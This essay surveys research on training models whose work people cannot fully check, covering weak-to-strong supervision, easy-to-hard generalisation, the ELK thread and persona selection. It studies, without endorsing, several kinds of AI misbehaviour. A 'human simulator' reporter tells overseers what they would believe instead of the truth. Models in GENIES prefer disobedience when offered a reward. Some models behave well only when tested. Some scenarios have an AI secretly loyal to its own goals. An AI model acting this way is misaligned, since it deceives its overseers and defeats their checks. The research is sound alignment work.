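Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman model, and thought both might make the results look too good.

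The first difference is that pretraining makes language models very good at predicting what people will say, but it did not train the students to predict what a small model would say. When a curator's dataset contains a human mistake, the model already knows how to answer like a person who would make it. The test that included the supervisor's verdict in the question shows how badly things can go when a model can easily imitate its supervisor.

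The other difference is that the students' earlier training data probably included the tasks, at least indirectly. Simple science questions and their answers are common on the web, so fine-tuning may only have had to bring out what the student had already learned. If a model becomes better than people at a task, no text will contain examples of performance at that level, and the ability may be harder to bring out.

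Burns and colleagues tested this second worry with image models pretrained on unlabelled pictures. The supervisor, an old network called AlexNet, recognised 56.6% of images correctly. Two students trained on its labels reached 60.7% and 64.2%, closing 58% and 42% of the gap. This suggests that faulty labels can draw out an ability that nobody demonstrated in the model's pretraining data. The result doesn't address the worry about imitation, because image models have no more reason to have learned AlexNet's habits than language models do.

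The experiment may also understate how well human supervision would work. GPT-2 is a very poor supervisor, while a good doctor is right about most medical questions and can look things up. On the language tasks, students recovered more of the gap when they had better supervisors. A developer who uses experts will therefore start with better labels than most of those in the experiment, but the mistakes in them will be more like the ones people make. Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models, but follow-up work has mostly kept using small models as supervisors.

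### Choosing which labels to trust

A developer could try to leave out any labels that do harm. Lang and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. When the estimate was high, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise, it trained on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, accuracy on three tests was as follows:

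| Test | Supervisor | Student using all weak labels | Student using them selectively | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| Common-sense reading questions | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

Being selective helped every time, but the student stayed far below the ceiling on both reading tests. With the confidence loss, it scored only 62.2% on the yes-or-no questions, worse than GPT-2 itself.

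GPT-2 made the errors here, and they don't resemble an expert's. The method also needed correct labels from other datasets to train the model to estimate whether it can answer a question correctly. These estimates worked across fairly different subjects, so a developer might be able to train the model to make them on medicine and use them elsewhere. But a model that has learned a misconception from the web may well give its wrong answer a high estimate, and would then be trained on the misconception.

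Other methods judge a label by whether several supervisors agree on it. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, wanted to train a model that marks each step in an argument about biology, such as how switching off one gene affects another. Experts were too expensive for 351,000 chains of reasoning, so automated judges labelled the steps. For each step, the researchers calculated

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \text{Var}(\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_M)$$

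where each ℓ is 1 if a judge called the step correct and 0 if not. They also averaged this figure over similar steps. They sorted the steps by both measures and used the result to choose a balanced set of examples and to leave out some of the labels. The resulting model did competitively with fewer labelled steps.

Chan and colleagues warn that a model trained naively on such labels will imitate the "systemic errors and biases" of the automated judges. Their measures catch errors on which the judges disagree. If all the judges make the same mistake, the variance is 0 and the agreement is 1, the maximum. If they make it throughout a topic, similar steps will also score 1, and the mistaken labels will look like the most reliable part of the data. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that a label's estimated reliability equals its chance of being correct, which isn't true when the judges share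 a mistake. Several of the judges were language models, so their errors may be more like human misconceptions than GPT-2's were, but the experiment did not measure this.

Curators can also make mistakes on unfamiliar examples. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a different machine. They trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs, had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, and trained a student on those labels. Students usually outperform their supervisors in such experiments, but for 11 of the 19 distortions the student did worse. This exception is important because curators often face a similar situation, since the hardest examples tend to be unlike those they learned on.

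Their remedy uses several supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each one. It beat the best alternative by more than 30% on unfamiliar data, in tests that included tissue slides from different hospitals and a switch from Indian to American medical exam questions. In most cases, the student gave the most weight to the best supervisor, even though it had no correct labels to compare them with.

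This is perhaps the recent experiment that best matches how experts go wrong, because its supervisors failed outside their experience. But the supervisors were mostly copies of one network trained from different random starting points, and the method depends on some of them being better than others. It also starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree. If human experts shared a mistake, those examples would include the ones that most need correcting.

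### Bias that remains after training

Theoretical work helps explain why some errors disappear in training and others don't. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a simplified model with weights *w*, for which the ideal weights are *v*\*. They showed that near the ideal weights, training on weak labels satisfies

$$\langle \nabla L(w),\, w - v^* \rangle \;\ge\; \mu \lVert w - v^* \rVert^2 - \varphi \lVert w - v^* \rVert$$

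The left side measures how strongly an average training step pulls the weights towards the ideal. The constant μ depends on the task, and φ is a limit on how far the supervisor's systematic errors can distort the pull. Dividing by the distance shows that the right side is positive only while

$$\lVert w - v^* \rVert > \varphi / \mu$$

So training moves the student closer to the truth until it is within φ/μ of it, after which the inequality no longer guarantees further progress. Random errors don't contribute to φ because they cancel out on average. More examples from the same biased supervisor therefore don't reduce this distance, but halving the bias halves it.

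The inequality holds only if the student starts close enough to the ideal, and pretraining brings it there. Yao and colleagues tested this on hundreds of versions of real language models, saved during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Versions from early in pretraining failed to outperform their supervisors, but the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly later. This supports the idea that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has rather than supply it. The supervisors were again models rather than humans, and the theory treats their bias as a single number, so it doesn't predict whether human bias would be large or small.

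One source of such bias is spurious correlation, where a feature happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. An example is the mark of a hospital that treats the most serious cases. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses the problem mathematically and splits the errors of supervisor and student into a part from noisy labels and a part from the correlation. The student inherits less of the supervisor's error when the two represent the misleading feature differently. People do rely on misleading cues, such as a confident tone, and models trained on human text may represent these cues much as people do. In that case, they would inherit more of the error.

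The student can also be most confident where the supervisor is weakest. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines this on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It finds that the variance of the strong model's confidence may give early warning of such failures. Tests on the supervisor's blind spots can then help show whether the student inherited an error or developed one where the supervisor was unsure. This would be useful to a curator, but someone still has to find the blind spots, and when the supervisors are human, the people looking may share them.

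### Automated research on the problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that work on weak-to-strong training by proposing methods, running experiments and building on the results. In the experiment, a model with half a billion parameters supervised a student with four billion. Anthropic reports that two human researchers first spent seven days improving four of the best existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

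A PGR of 0.97 means that the student performed almost as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. This seems to nearly solve the problem that Burns and colleagues posed, but the result came from one chat dataset and two small models, and the gains "vanished in production", according to a headline in The Decoder. The supervisor was again a small model, so the methods may have exploited regularities in its mistakes that human mistakes don't have.

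The agents could also send their results to a server for evaluation. Curators of a hard-to-evaluate task can't do this, because calculating a PGR requires correct labels to measure both the ceiling and the student. So although the student trained on faulty labels, the agents had feedback based on correct ones during hundreds of hours of trial and error in search of a good training method. This is a reasonable way to find methods, provided they also work on tasks where no such score exists.

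Bowkis and colleagues argue that this last step is the hard one. To trust a training method on a task that people judge badly, developers need either to predict reliably how the method will generalise or to evaluate the model's performance there. They also expect systematic errors in research by AI agents to be harder to find than those in human research, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

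## From examples people can check to tasks they cannot

To avoid training the model on their own mistakes, curators could leave out every example they might have got wrong. They would fine-tune the model only on questions that people can answer correctly, and rely on it to do equally well on the rest. Such a dataset has good outputs and no systematic errors, so it meets the first two of the four conditions. Success then depends on the third condition, that what the model learns carries over to other tasks as intended.

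Fine-tuning on examples people can check looks like the most promising use of curated data for hard-to-evaluate tasks, because people never have to judge answers they can't evaluate. However, correct answers to easy questions may not determine what the model should do on hard ones.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose doctors answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, choosing only questions on which the evidence is clear. A model could fit their answers by giving the true answer each time, as far as its knowledge allows. It could also fit them by giving the answer that a careful doctor would accept. Let *t*(*x*) be the true answer to question *x*, *h*(*x*) the answer a careful doctor would accept, and *C* the set of checked questions. Every answer in the dataset is both true and acceptable, so

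$$t(x) = h(x)\ \text{ for every } x \in C, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad L(t) = L(h)$$

where *L* is the training loss. The two rules keep the same loss however many questions the doctors add, provided they can check them all. They part only outside *C*, for example on whether two drugs interact in a way that no doctor has noticed. A model that follows *t* would warn the patient if it had picked up the interaction from case reports. A model that follows *h* would call the combination safe.

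Leaving out doubtful examples still helps, because mistakes make training favour *h* over *t*. Suppose ten of the 1,000 answers are wrong but every careful doctor would accept them, and that a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. A model that follows *h* fits all 1,000 answers and has a loss of 0.010. A model that follows *t* confidently contradicts the dataset ten times, which raises its loss to 0.056. Removing the ten mistakes makes the losses equal again but gives *t* no advantage.

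Curators can rule out cruder versions of *h*, for example by including questions that most doctors get wrong but that a large clinical trial has settled. A model that gives the answer a typical doctor would accept does badly on these questions in training, but one that gives the answer a doctor would accept after reading the trial still fits the data perfectly.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

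The best-known version of this problem is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program uses these predictions to find actions whose results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever is happening. The model may well represent the tampering, since that helps it predict the picture, but the tampering isn't visible in the picture.

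The usual illustration is a vault containing a diamond. Developers add a "reporter" to the predictor and train it to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People create the training examples by watching videos of situations simple enough for them to understand and answering the same questions.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two reporters that could result. It models the predictor and the human as each having a Bayes net, which is a map of how the parts of a situation depend on one another. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's map that corresponds to the human's idea of the diamond and reports what it finds there. The human simulator translates only the observations, then answers with what a human who saw them would conclude. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera,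 the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Both reporters answer all the training questions correctly. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would rule out the human simulator, and its *ELK prize results* discusses one idea. A human simulator ignores much of what the predictor represents, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more or depend more on the predictor's state. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that fit the observations. Its answers would vary more without being more truthful.

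A fine-tuned language model combines the predictor and the reporter in one network. The human simulator may be a greater danger in such a model than in the vault example, because the model is already good at predicting what people will say.

### How likely the wrong rule is

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* argues that an AI trained this way would have no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner believes, and might as well flip a coin to choose between them. But training can be more likely to find one rule than another even when both fit the data equally well.

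Many different rules fit any dataset. A thousand correct sums of numbers below 100 fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule that adds numbers below 100 and answers zero for all larger ones. Nobody would expect a capable model to learn the second rule. The rule it learns depends partly on what it learned in pretraining and on how easily training can adjust the weights to produce each rule. Checked examples therefore don't rule out the human simulator, but that doesn't show that a model is likely to learn it.

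There are reasons to expect either outcome, but they don't establish how likely each one is. If a model can already distinguish true from false, reporting that distinction may be easier than working out what a particular kind of person would accept. But predicting what a careful doctor would write is close to what the model learned to do in pretraining.

Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about how models generalise in 2021, in comments on a draft of her post about aligning models. Cotra had described some theoretical research as assuming that models generalise in a "pessimal" way. Yudkowsky found the word strange because he thought the assumption fit all experience with machine learning so far. He suggested that a model may get a new example of a familiar kind right without having learned the concept a human would learn.

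Cotra replied that she meant "pessimal" in a technical sense. If several generalisations fit the training data equally well, the pessimal assumption is that the model learns the one worst for humans. She argued that this is still a worst-case assumption even if it is very probable. She knew many alignment researchers who did not think it very probable, because neural networks often generalise in human-like ways. She hadn't found their arguments especially compelling but remained uncertain.

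A reader of their exchange pointed out that at least one model that fits GPT-3's training data is probably a sadistic superintelligence, and that GPT-3 clearly isn't one. So training doesn't always produce the worst model that fits the data. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's objection, because a model can learn the wrong concept without learning the worst one.

More recently, Friedl (2026) formalised the argument mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. He used causal influence diagrams, which can describe how an agent's training environment relates to the agent's picture of the world. He shows that in some circumstances, correct feedback gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly during training. But he also proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

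The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it is consistent with a strategy that would produce an honest model 99 times out of 100. It is also consistent with a reliable method that would use the network's internal state as well as its behaviour. Experiments are needed to determine how often checked examples lead to honest answers elsewhere.

### Christiano's proposed experiment

Paul Christiano had suggested such an experiment earlier in 2021. A model pretrained on English and French text uses grammar, word meanings and tone to predict French sentences, so it must have some knowledge of all three. Suppose its trainers speak only English. They can use a textbook and a dictionary to check its answers about grammar and word meanings, and they fine-tune it on those questions. They can't check its answers about tone, such as whether an author sounds angry or sad. Bilingual speakers who had no part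 in the training then mark those answers. Since the model already uses tone to make predictions, a poor result would suggest that training it to answer accurately about grammar and word meanings had not made it answer accurately about tone.

Christiano wanted to use only three to five kinds of question, although models usually generalise better from more variety. He thought the real problem would also involve a few large jumps in difficulty. People can answer some questions quickly and others only with careful thought. On harder questions, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and on the hardest they never get the right answer.

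He guessed that training on two kinds of question would not be enough for the third, so he suggested also rewarding plausible-looking answers about tone. Someone who speaks no French can still see that a definition of a single word doesn't answer a question about the author's mood. The model would then have to give either true answers about tone or convincing false ones, and true answers might be easier to learn if it already answered truthfully about grammar. He put the chance of a strong positive result at roughly 50%.

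One reader put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The reader was wary of rewarding plausibility, expecting the model's answers to become much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, which would hide the problem. This is a good reason not to add answers to a curated dataset merely because they look right.

The experiment might also succeed only because the model has read honest explanations of French. Christiano pointed out that the web contains many of these, but no explanations of things that nobody understands. He suggested also testing models that play Go or StarCraft, which could answer questions about a game without having read human explanations of it.

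Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested such techniques on models that make statements they believe to be false. The best techniques included fine-tuning on generic examples that discourage deception. This is encouraging for curated data because the examples did not have to be specific to each kind of lie. But to measure the improvement, the researchers needed settings in which they could tell that a model was lying.

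*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training models with oversight of varying quality so that they can later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging them. This resembles Steiner's idea of asking for a higher score than any in the dataset. The model might learn how answers change as oversight improves, but extrapolating that trend could produce either true answers or whatever the most thorough human would accept.

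### Easy questions in training, hard questions in the test

Most experiments have tested easy-to-hard generalisation, in which researchers train a model on easy questions with correct answers and then test it on harder ones. In weak-to-strong experiments, the training answers instead contain a weaker model's mistakes.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and mathematical word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and how hard smaller models found a question. These measures often disagreed.

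Their main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. In some experiments they put up to ten solved examples in the prompt and left the model's weights alone. In others, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal state or fine-tuned the model lightly on 160 examples. They compared the results using the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

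SGR is calculated from a model's scores on hard questions after training on easy examples, after training on hard examples, and without any examples. A model that scores 50% without examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones has an SGR of 80%, because easy examples raised its score by 8 points and hard ones raised it by 10.

With examples in the prompt, the SGR was between 70% and 100% on every human measure of difficulty. Light fine-tuning gave results in the same range on three of the four datasets but seemed to do worse on the word problems. Larger gaps in difficulty also lowered the SGR. For college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

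Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues added errors to the training answers, at twice the rate for hard examples as for easy ones. Once the error rates reached 10% for easy examples and 20% for hard ones, training on the easy examples gave better results on hard questions. This supports leaving out examples whose answers are doubtful, at least when people can answer the easier ones much more reliably.

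The researchers think that easy examples bring out knowledge from pretraining largely regardless of difficulty, perhaps by drawing on the model's representation of truth. Trivially simple examples in the same format gave different results, so the model probably learned more than the format.

However, SGR doesn't measure how well the model did. If training on hard examples adds only two percentage points, an SGR of 100% means that training on easy examples also added two. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the test questions had appeared in the pretraining data. They also warned that their results might not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, for which almost no amount of human effort can produce reliable answers.

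The experiment shows that training on easy questions can bring out answers to harder ones. Its more basic limitation is that it cannot show whether the model has learned *t* or *h*. The college questions had answers that experts accept, so a model that always tells the truth and a model that always gives the answer an expert would accept would both get full marks.

### A less favourable replication

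Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker generalisation. They defined difficulty by what models get wrong, using the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It assigns an ability θ to each model and a difficulty β to each question so as to best explain which questions the models answered correctly:

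$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%.

The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Models usually improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, training on the easiest group helped with nearby groups, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. When the training and test groups were far apart in difficulty, fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than they had before training. Training on the hardest questions did not reliably help with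 easy ones either.

The two papers seem to disagree partly because they mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty had little relation to how hard questions are for models. The strongest correlation, between answer length and model difficulty on a set of mathematics problems, was 0.56, and several others were negative. Many questions that people find easy must therefore be hard for models. A dataset chosen because people can check it would probably include some of these questions, and training on them might help a model answer questions that people find hard.

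This explanation is speculative, but it would make both results less surprising. The starting models also differed, since Kordi and colleagues used models that had already been instruction-tuned, which left less for further fine-tuning to bring out. Curators should choose examples mainly by whether people can check them, but the difficulty of a task for models may better predict how far the training generalizes.

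Other recent results suggest that supervised fine-tuning is not the best way to use easy examples. *MetaLint* (2025) trains models to find violations of good coding practice. The easy rules came from an automatic checker and the hard ones from a manually curated set of Python guidelines. Supervised fine-tuning on the easy rules made a Qwen model worse at applying the hard ones and a Llama model slightly better. It was still useful for teaching the right format before preference training, which did more to encourage generalisation.

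*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on tasks such as planning, where a model might train on plans with three steps and then have to make plans with five. Training only on easy tasks improved performance on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or negative. So a curator also has to consider whether hard tasks look different from easy ones.

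### Training a judge instead of a writer

Easy examples might be more useful for training a model to evaluate answers than for training it to write them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained models on solutions to the easy problems, levels 1 to 3, and gave them only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

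They first fine-tuned models to write solutions. On a test covering all five difficulty levels, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 35.4% after training on every level and 32.2% after training only on the easy ones. This small difference left fairly little room for hard demonstrations to improve the score.

The researchers then trained reward models on the easy problems to judge solutions, including whether each step was correct. They used these reward models in two ways. The first was weighted voting, in which the main model writes many solutions to a problem and each solution counts as a vote for its final answer. Solutions that the reward model scores higher get more weight. This beat ordinary majority voting, by a larger margin on hard problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the whole test.

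They also used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model. For hard problems, the reward came only from the reward model trained on easy ones. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, for two sources of easy solutions.

| Source of easy solutions | Levels 1–3, before | Levels 1–3, after | Levels 4–5, before | Levels 4–5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 28.2% | 45.4% | 12.2% | 14.9% |
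| MetaMath | 44.1% | 53.8% | 14.9% | 16.0% |

The better of the two models scored 34.0% overall, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. But most of its improvement came from problems the researchers classed as easy. The weighted-voting results support easy-to-hard evaluation better than these reinforcement-learning results do.

A programming experiment also gave some support. Researchers trained a 34-billion-parameter model and a reward model only on introductory problems, then tested them on harder ones. When the reward model chose among 16 attempts, instead of using a single attempt, the share of problems solved rose from 3.3% to 10.7% on interview problems and from 0% to 3% on 100 competition problems.

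These results give a curator reason to collect reliable judgements as well as good answers. But the results also depend on the structure of mathematics. A harder problem may need more steps and less obvious ideas, but a person or a model can often check each step separately. Judging whether ten safety studies share a false assumption is harder to divide into steps that can be checked this way.

The researchers had another advantage that a curator might lack. They used 500 further problems from all five levels to choose the best version of each model during reinforcement learning. They didn't train the models on the hard problems' answers, but those answers still influenced which versions they chose.

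### When good generalisation is misleading

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) looked for cases where the intended rule and other plausible rules give different answers. They studied reward models that choose which of two responses better follows an instruction, using 69 pairs of datasets, each with one for training and one for testing.

Some pairs tested large changes in subject, difficulty or format. Others tested for particular failures, such as preferring a common misconception or disobeying an instruction in return for an imaginary reward. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks but not to answer in capital letters, even though doing so would earn $100. A model that has learned to follow instructions should reject an answer in capitals.

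The main model was LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. Clymer and colleagues measured elicitation, the model's accuracy on the test task as a share of the accuracy it could reach by training on that kind of task directly:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on other data}}{\text{accuracy after training on the test task}}$$

Training on Python programming gave an elicitation of 87% on US history questions, and training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% on much harder puzzles. A developer who saw only these results might conclude that the model had learned a general rule for following instructions.

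In probing tests, a model trained on a broad mixture of ordinary instructions and academic questions often preferred a disobedient response when the prompt offered a reward for disobedience. It also favoured accurate answers when explicitly asked for inaccurate ones, and reproduced human misconceptions and reasoning errors.

The trained model's choices resembled those of the pretrained model, which picked the response it assigned a higher probability. The two models agreed on 70% of the test examples, while the trained model was right on only 66%. Clymer and colleagues considered whether the trained model had learned to treat probable text as good text, but found only weak evidence for this. They tentatively suggest that fine-tuning more easily picks up features that are common in pretraining data, such as those of a helpful or agreeable person.

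This shows the problem underlying the human simulator, because several rules fitted the training data and the model often learned one its developers did not intend. It is not quite the human simulator itself, since the model did not have to work out what an evaluator would accept. Larger models did better on the big changes of subject and format, but on average no better on the probing tests. Using more capable models may therefore improve the reassuring results without fixing the failures.

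The GENIES benchmark collects 15 difficult pairs. Ordinary light fine-tuning raised elicitation by 4 percentage points over the pretrained model, out of a possible improvement of about 48. The best method raised it by 12 points. This method compared the internal states that good and bad responses produced and used the difference to judge new responses. Its accuracy was still close to chance or worse on six of the 15 pairs.

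Those pairs are not a representative sample, because the researchers chose them partly for poor generalisation. LLaMA is also far behind current models, which have had much more training on instructions. A curator who found these failures could often fix them by adding examples, such as responses that correctly turn down the $100. This requires finding the failure and knowing the right response. Both are possible on the benchmark because its authors wrote or selected the tests, but a curator may be unable to do either on a task that is hard to evaluate.

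### Validating a training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which developers care about, from the training proxy, an easier task they train the model on. Their example of a true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. A possible proxy is predicting the results of honesty tests that already exist. To predict those results well, a model might need to learn what makes other models honest or dishonest, which should also help it design a new experiment.

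A model fine-tuned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might learn the peculiarities of those tests instead of how to recognize an honest model. If the tests can't distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well only when tested, learning to predict their results perfectly won't teach the fine-tuned model to make that distinction. Adding more results from the same tests would give curators more correct examples, but it wouldn't close the gap between predicting test results and recognizing honest models.

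A good proxy must also remain good once the model is deployed. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between two shifts, one from the proxy to the true task and one from training to deployment. They worry less about the second because developers can keep training the model on examples from actual use. But for a hard-to-evaluate task, new examples help only if someone can supply a useful training signal for them.

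Developers therefore have to validate a proxy by either predicting how training on it will generalise or evaluating performance on the true task. There is some evidence that generalisation is predictable. In the GENIES experiments, a 13-billion-parameter model's results across the 69 pairs had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the 30-billion-parameter model. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.74. Developers could save compute by using small models to discard unpromising proxies. But all these models were within about a factor of ten in size, and the tests had known answers, so the correlations don't establish that the same pattern would hold on tasks humans can't reliably judge.

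Easy-to-hard experiments use the other approach, checking performance on the true task. Hase and colleagues could calculate the SGR because they had answers to the college questions. Sun and colleagues could tell that their reward models helped because they had answers to the level 4 and 5 problems. All four studies, including the negative results from Kordi and colleagues and the probing tests in GENIES, treated some questions as hard during training but marked the results with known answers.

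The completed research projects that Bowkis and colleagues want to study could also be used to test proxies, if the projects finished after the model's training data ends. More projects would qualify if the model were older. Some of the results would have surprised experts, so in those cases the truth differs from what a careful expert would have accepted at the time. Consistently getting such cases right would be better evidence that a model is not a human simulator than passing a college exam. The test would still cover only questions that researchers eventually settled.

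## The view that a dataset only has to select a disposition the model already has

Nobody would need to mark a model's answers to hard questions if fine-tuning didn't have to teach it how to answer them. Pretraining may already have given the model a disposition to work carefully and report honestly, among many other dispositions, and a dataset might only have to bring that one out. This is the strongest argument that curated data may be enough. It has three premises:

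1. Pretraining has already taught the model what honest, careful work is.
2. Fine-tuning picks out one of the many characters the model can play.
3. A character picked out on easy tasks will also try its best on hard ones.

If all three are true, curators can train the model on a thousand careful, honest answers to questions they understand, and it will take on the character of someone who would write such answers. It will then apply everything it knows, in that character, to questions the curators don't understand. People rely on something like this when they hire a specialist. A patient can't check a surgeon's decisions during an operation, but can notice whether the surgeon answers simple questions frankly and admits uncertainty.

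The superficial alignment hypothesis was mainly about the format of answers. This argument goes further, because it also requires the dataset to select the model's motive for giving them.

### Characters learned in pretraining

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, set out the first two premises in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They don't claim the idea as their own, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

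To continue a story well, a model has to keep track of what the characters want and believe. One example is a passage, written partly by the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives a lukewarm reference. By predicting a great deal of such text, a model learns to simulate a wide range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems.

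Developers then give the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant is one more character, and fine-tuning refines the model's picture of the Assistant's traits. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would respond to the prompt that way. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

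Some of the evidence offered for this view comes from models that changed their behaviour without any demonstrations. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had not been trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so.

Other evidence comes from models' internal states. Researchers found a direction in these states, the "Assistant Axis", that separates assistant-like characters, such as helpful professionals, from others. This direction exists before fine-tuning, when it seems to represent people who resemble the Assistant. In another study, under 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the fine-tuned model.

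This is good evidence for the first premise, at least in the sense that pretrained models represent helpful, professional people and fine-tuning reuses those representations. Marks and colleagues warn that the evidence may look stronger than it is, because researchers may find features inherited from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones.

### Why a small dataset could be enough

In its strictest form, the second premise treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence. Let *A* be a careful character and *B* a careless one, and let *D* be a dataset of *N* prompts *x* and answers *y*. The odds that the Assistant is *A* rather than *B* become

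$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,A)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,B)}$$

Suppose that *B* starts out 100 times as probable as *A*, and that *A* would write a typical answer in the dataset with probability 0.9 and *B* with probability 0.6. Each example then multiplies the odds in favor of *A* by 1.5, and 20 examples multiply them by about 3,300. *A*, the careful character, is now about 33 times as probable as *B*. If fine-tuning works at all like this, that could explain why PALMS needed only 80 examples.

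The same arithmetic suggests that a dataset can contain some mistakes and still work. If *A* would make a certain mistake 1% of the time and *B* 20% of the time, one such mistake in the dataset divides the odds in favor of *A* by 20. About seven good examples offset it, so a thousand mostly good examples would still select the careful character.

Marks and colleagues think this strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence, and the numbers here are only illustrative. But the formula shows one weakness in the argument. If two characters would give the same answers to everything in the dataset, every factor in the product is 1, and fine-tuning doesn't change the odds from pretraining. An honest character and one that behaves well only where people can check would fit easy examples equally well, so the outcome depends on which was more probable before fine-tuning.

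### Making the right character more probable

Developers can try to change those starting odds by changing what the model reads in pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told that it is one. They used four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

- The baseline read ordinary text, mostly from the web.
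- For the second model, they filtered out most text about AI.
- The third read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations chose a harmful action.
- The fourth read the ordinary text plus a similar amount of documents in which the AI systems chose well.

The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction, and explained why the AI system had rejected the alternative.

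The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals, or make it look faithful while it is secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

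| Text the model read | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most AI content | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

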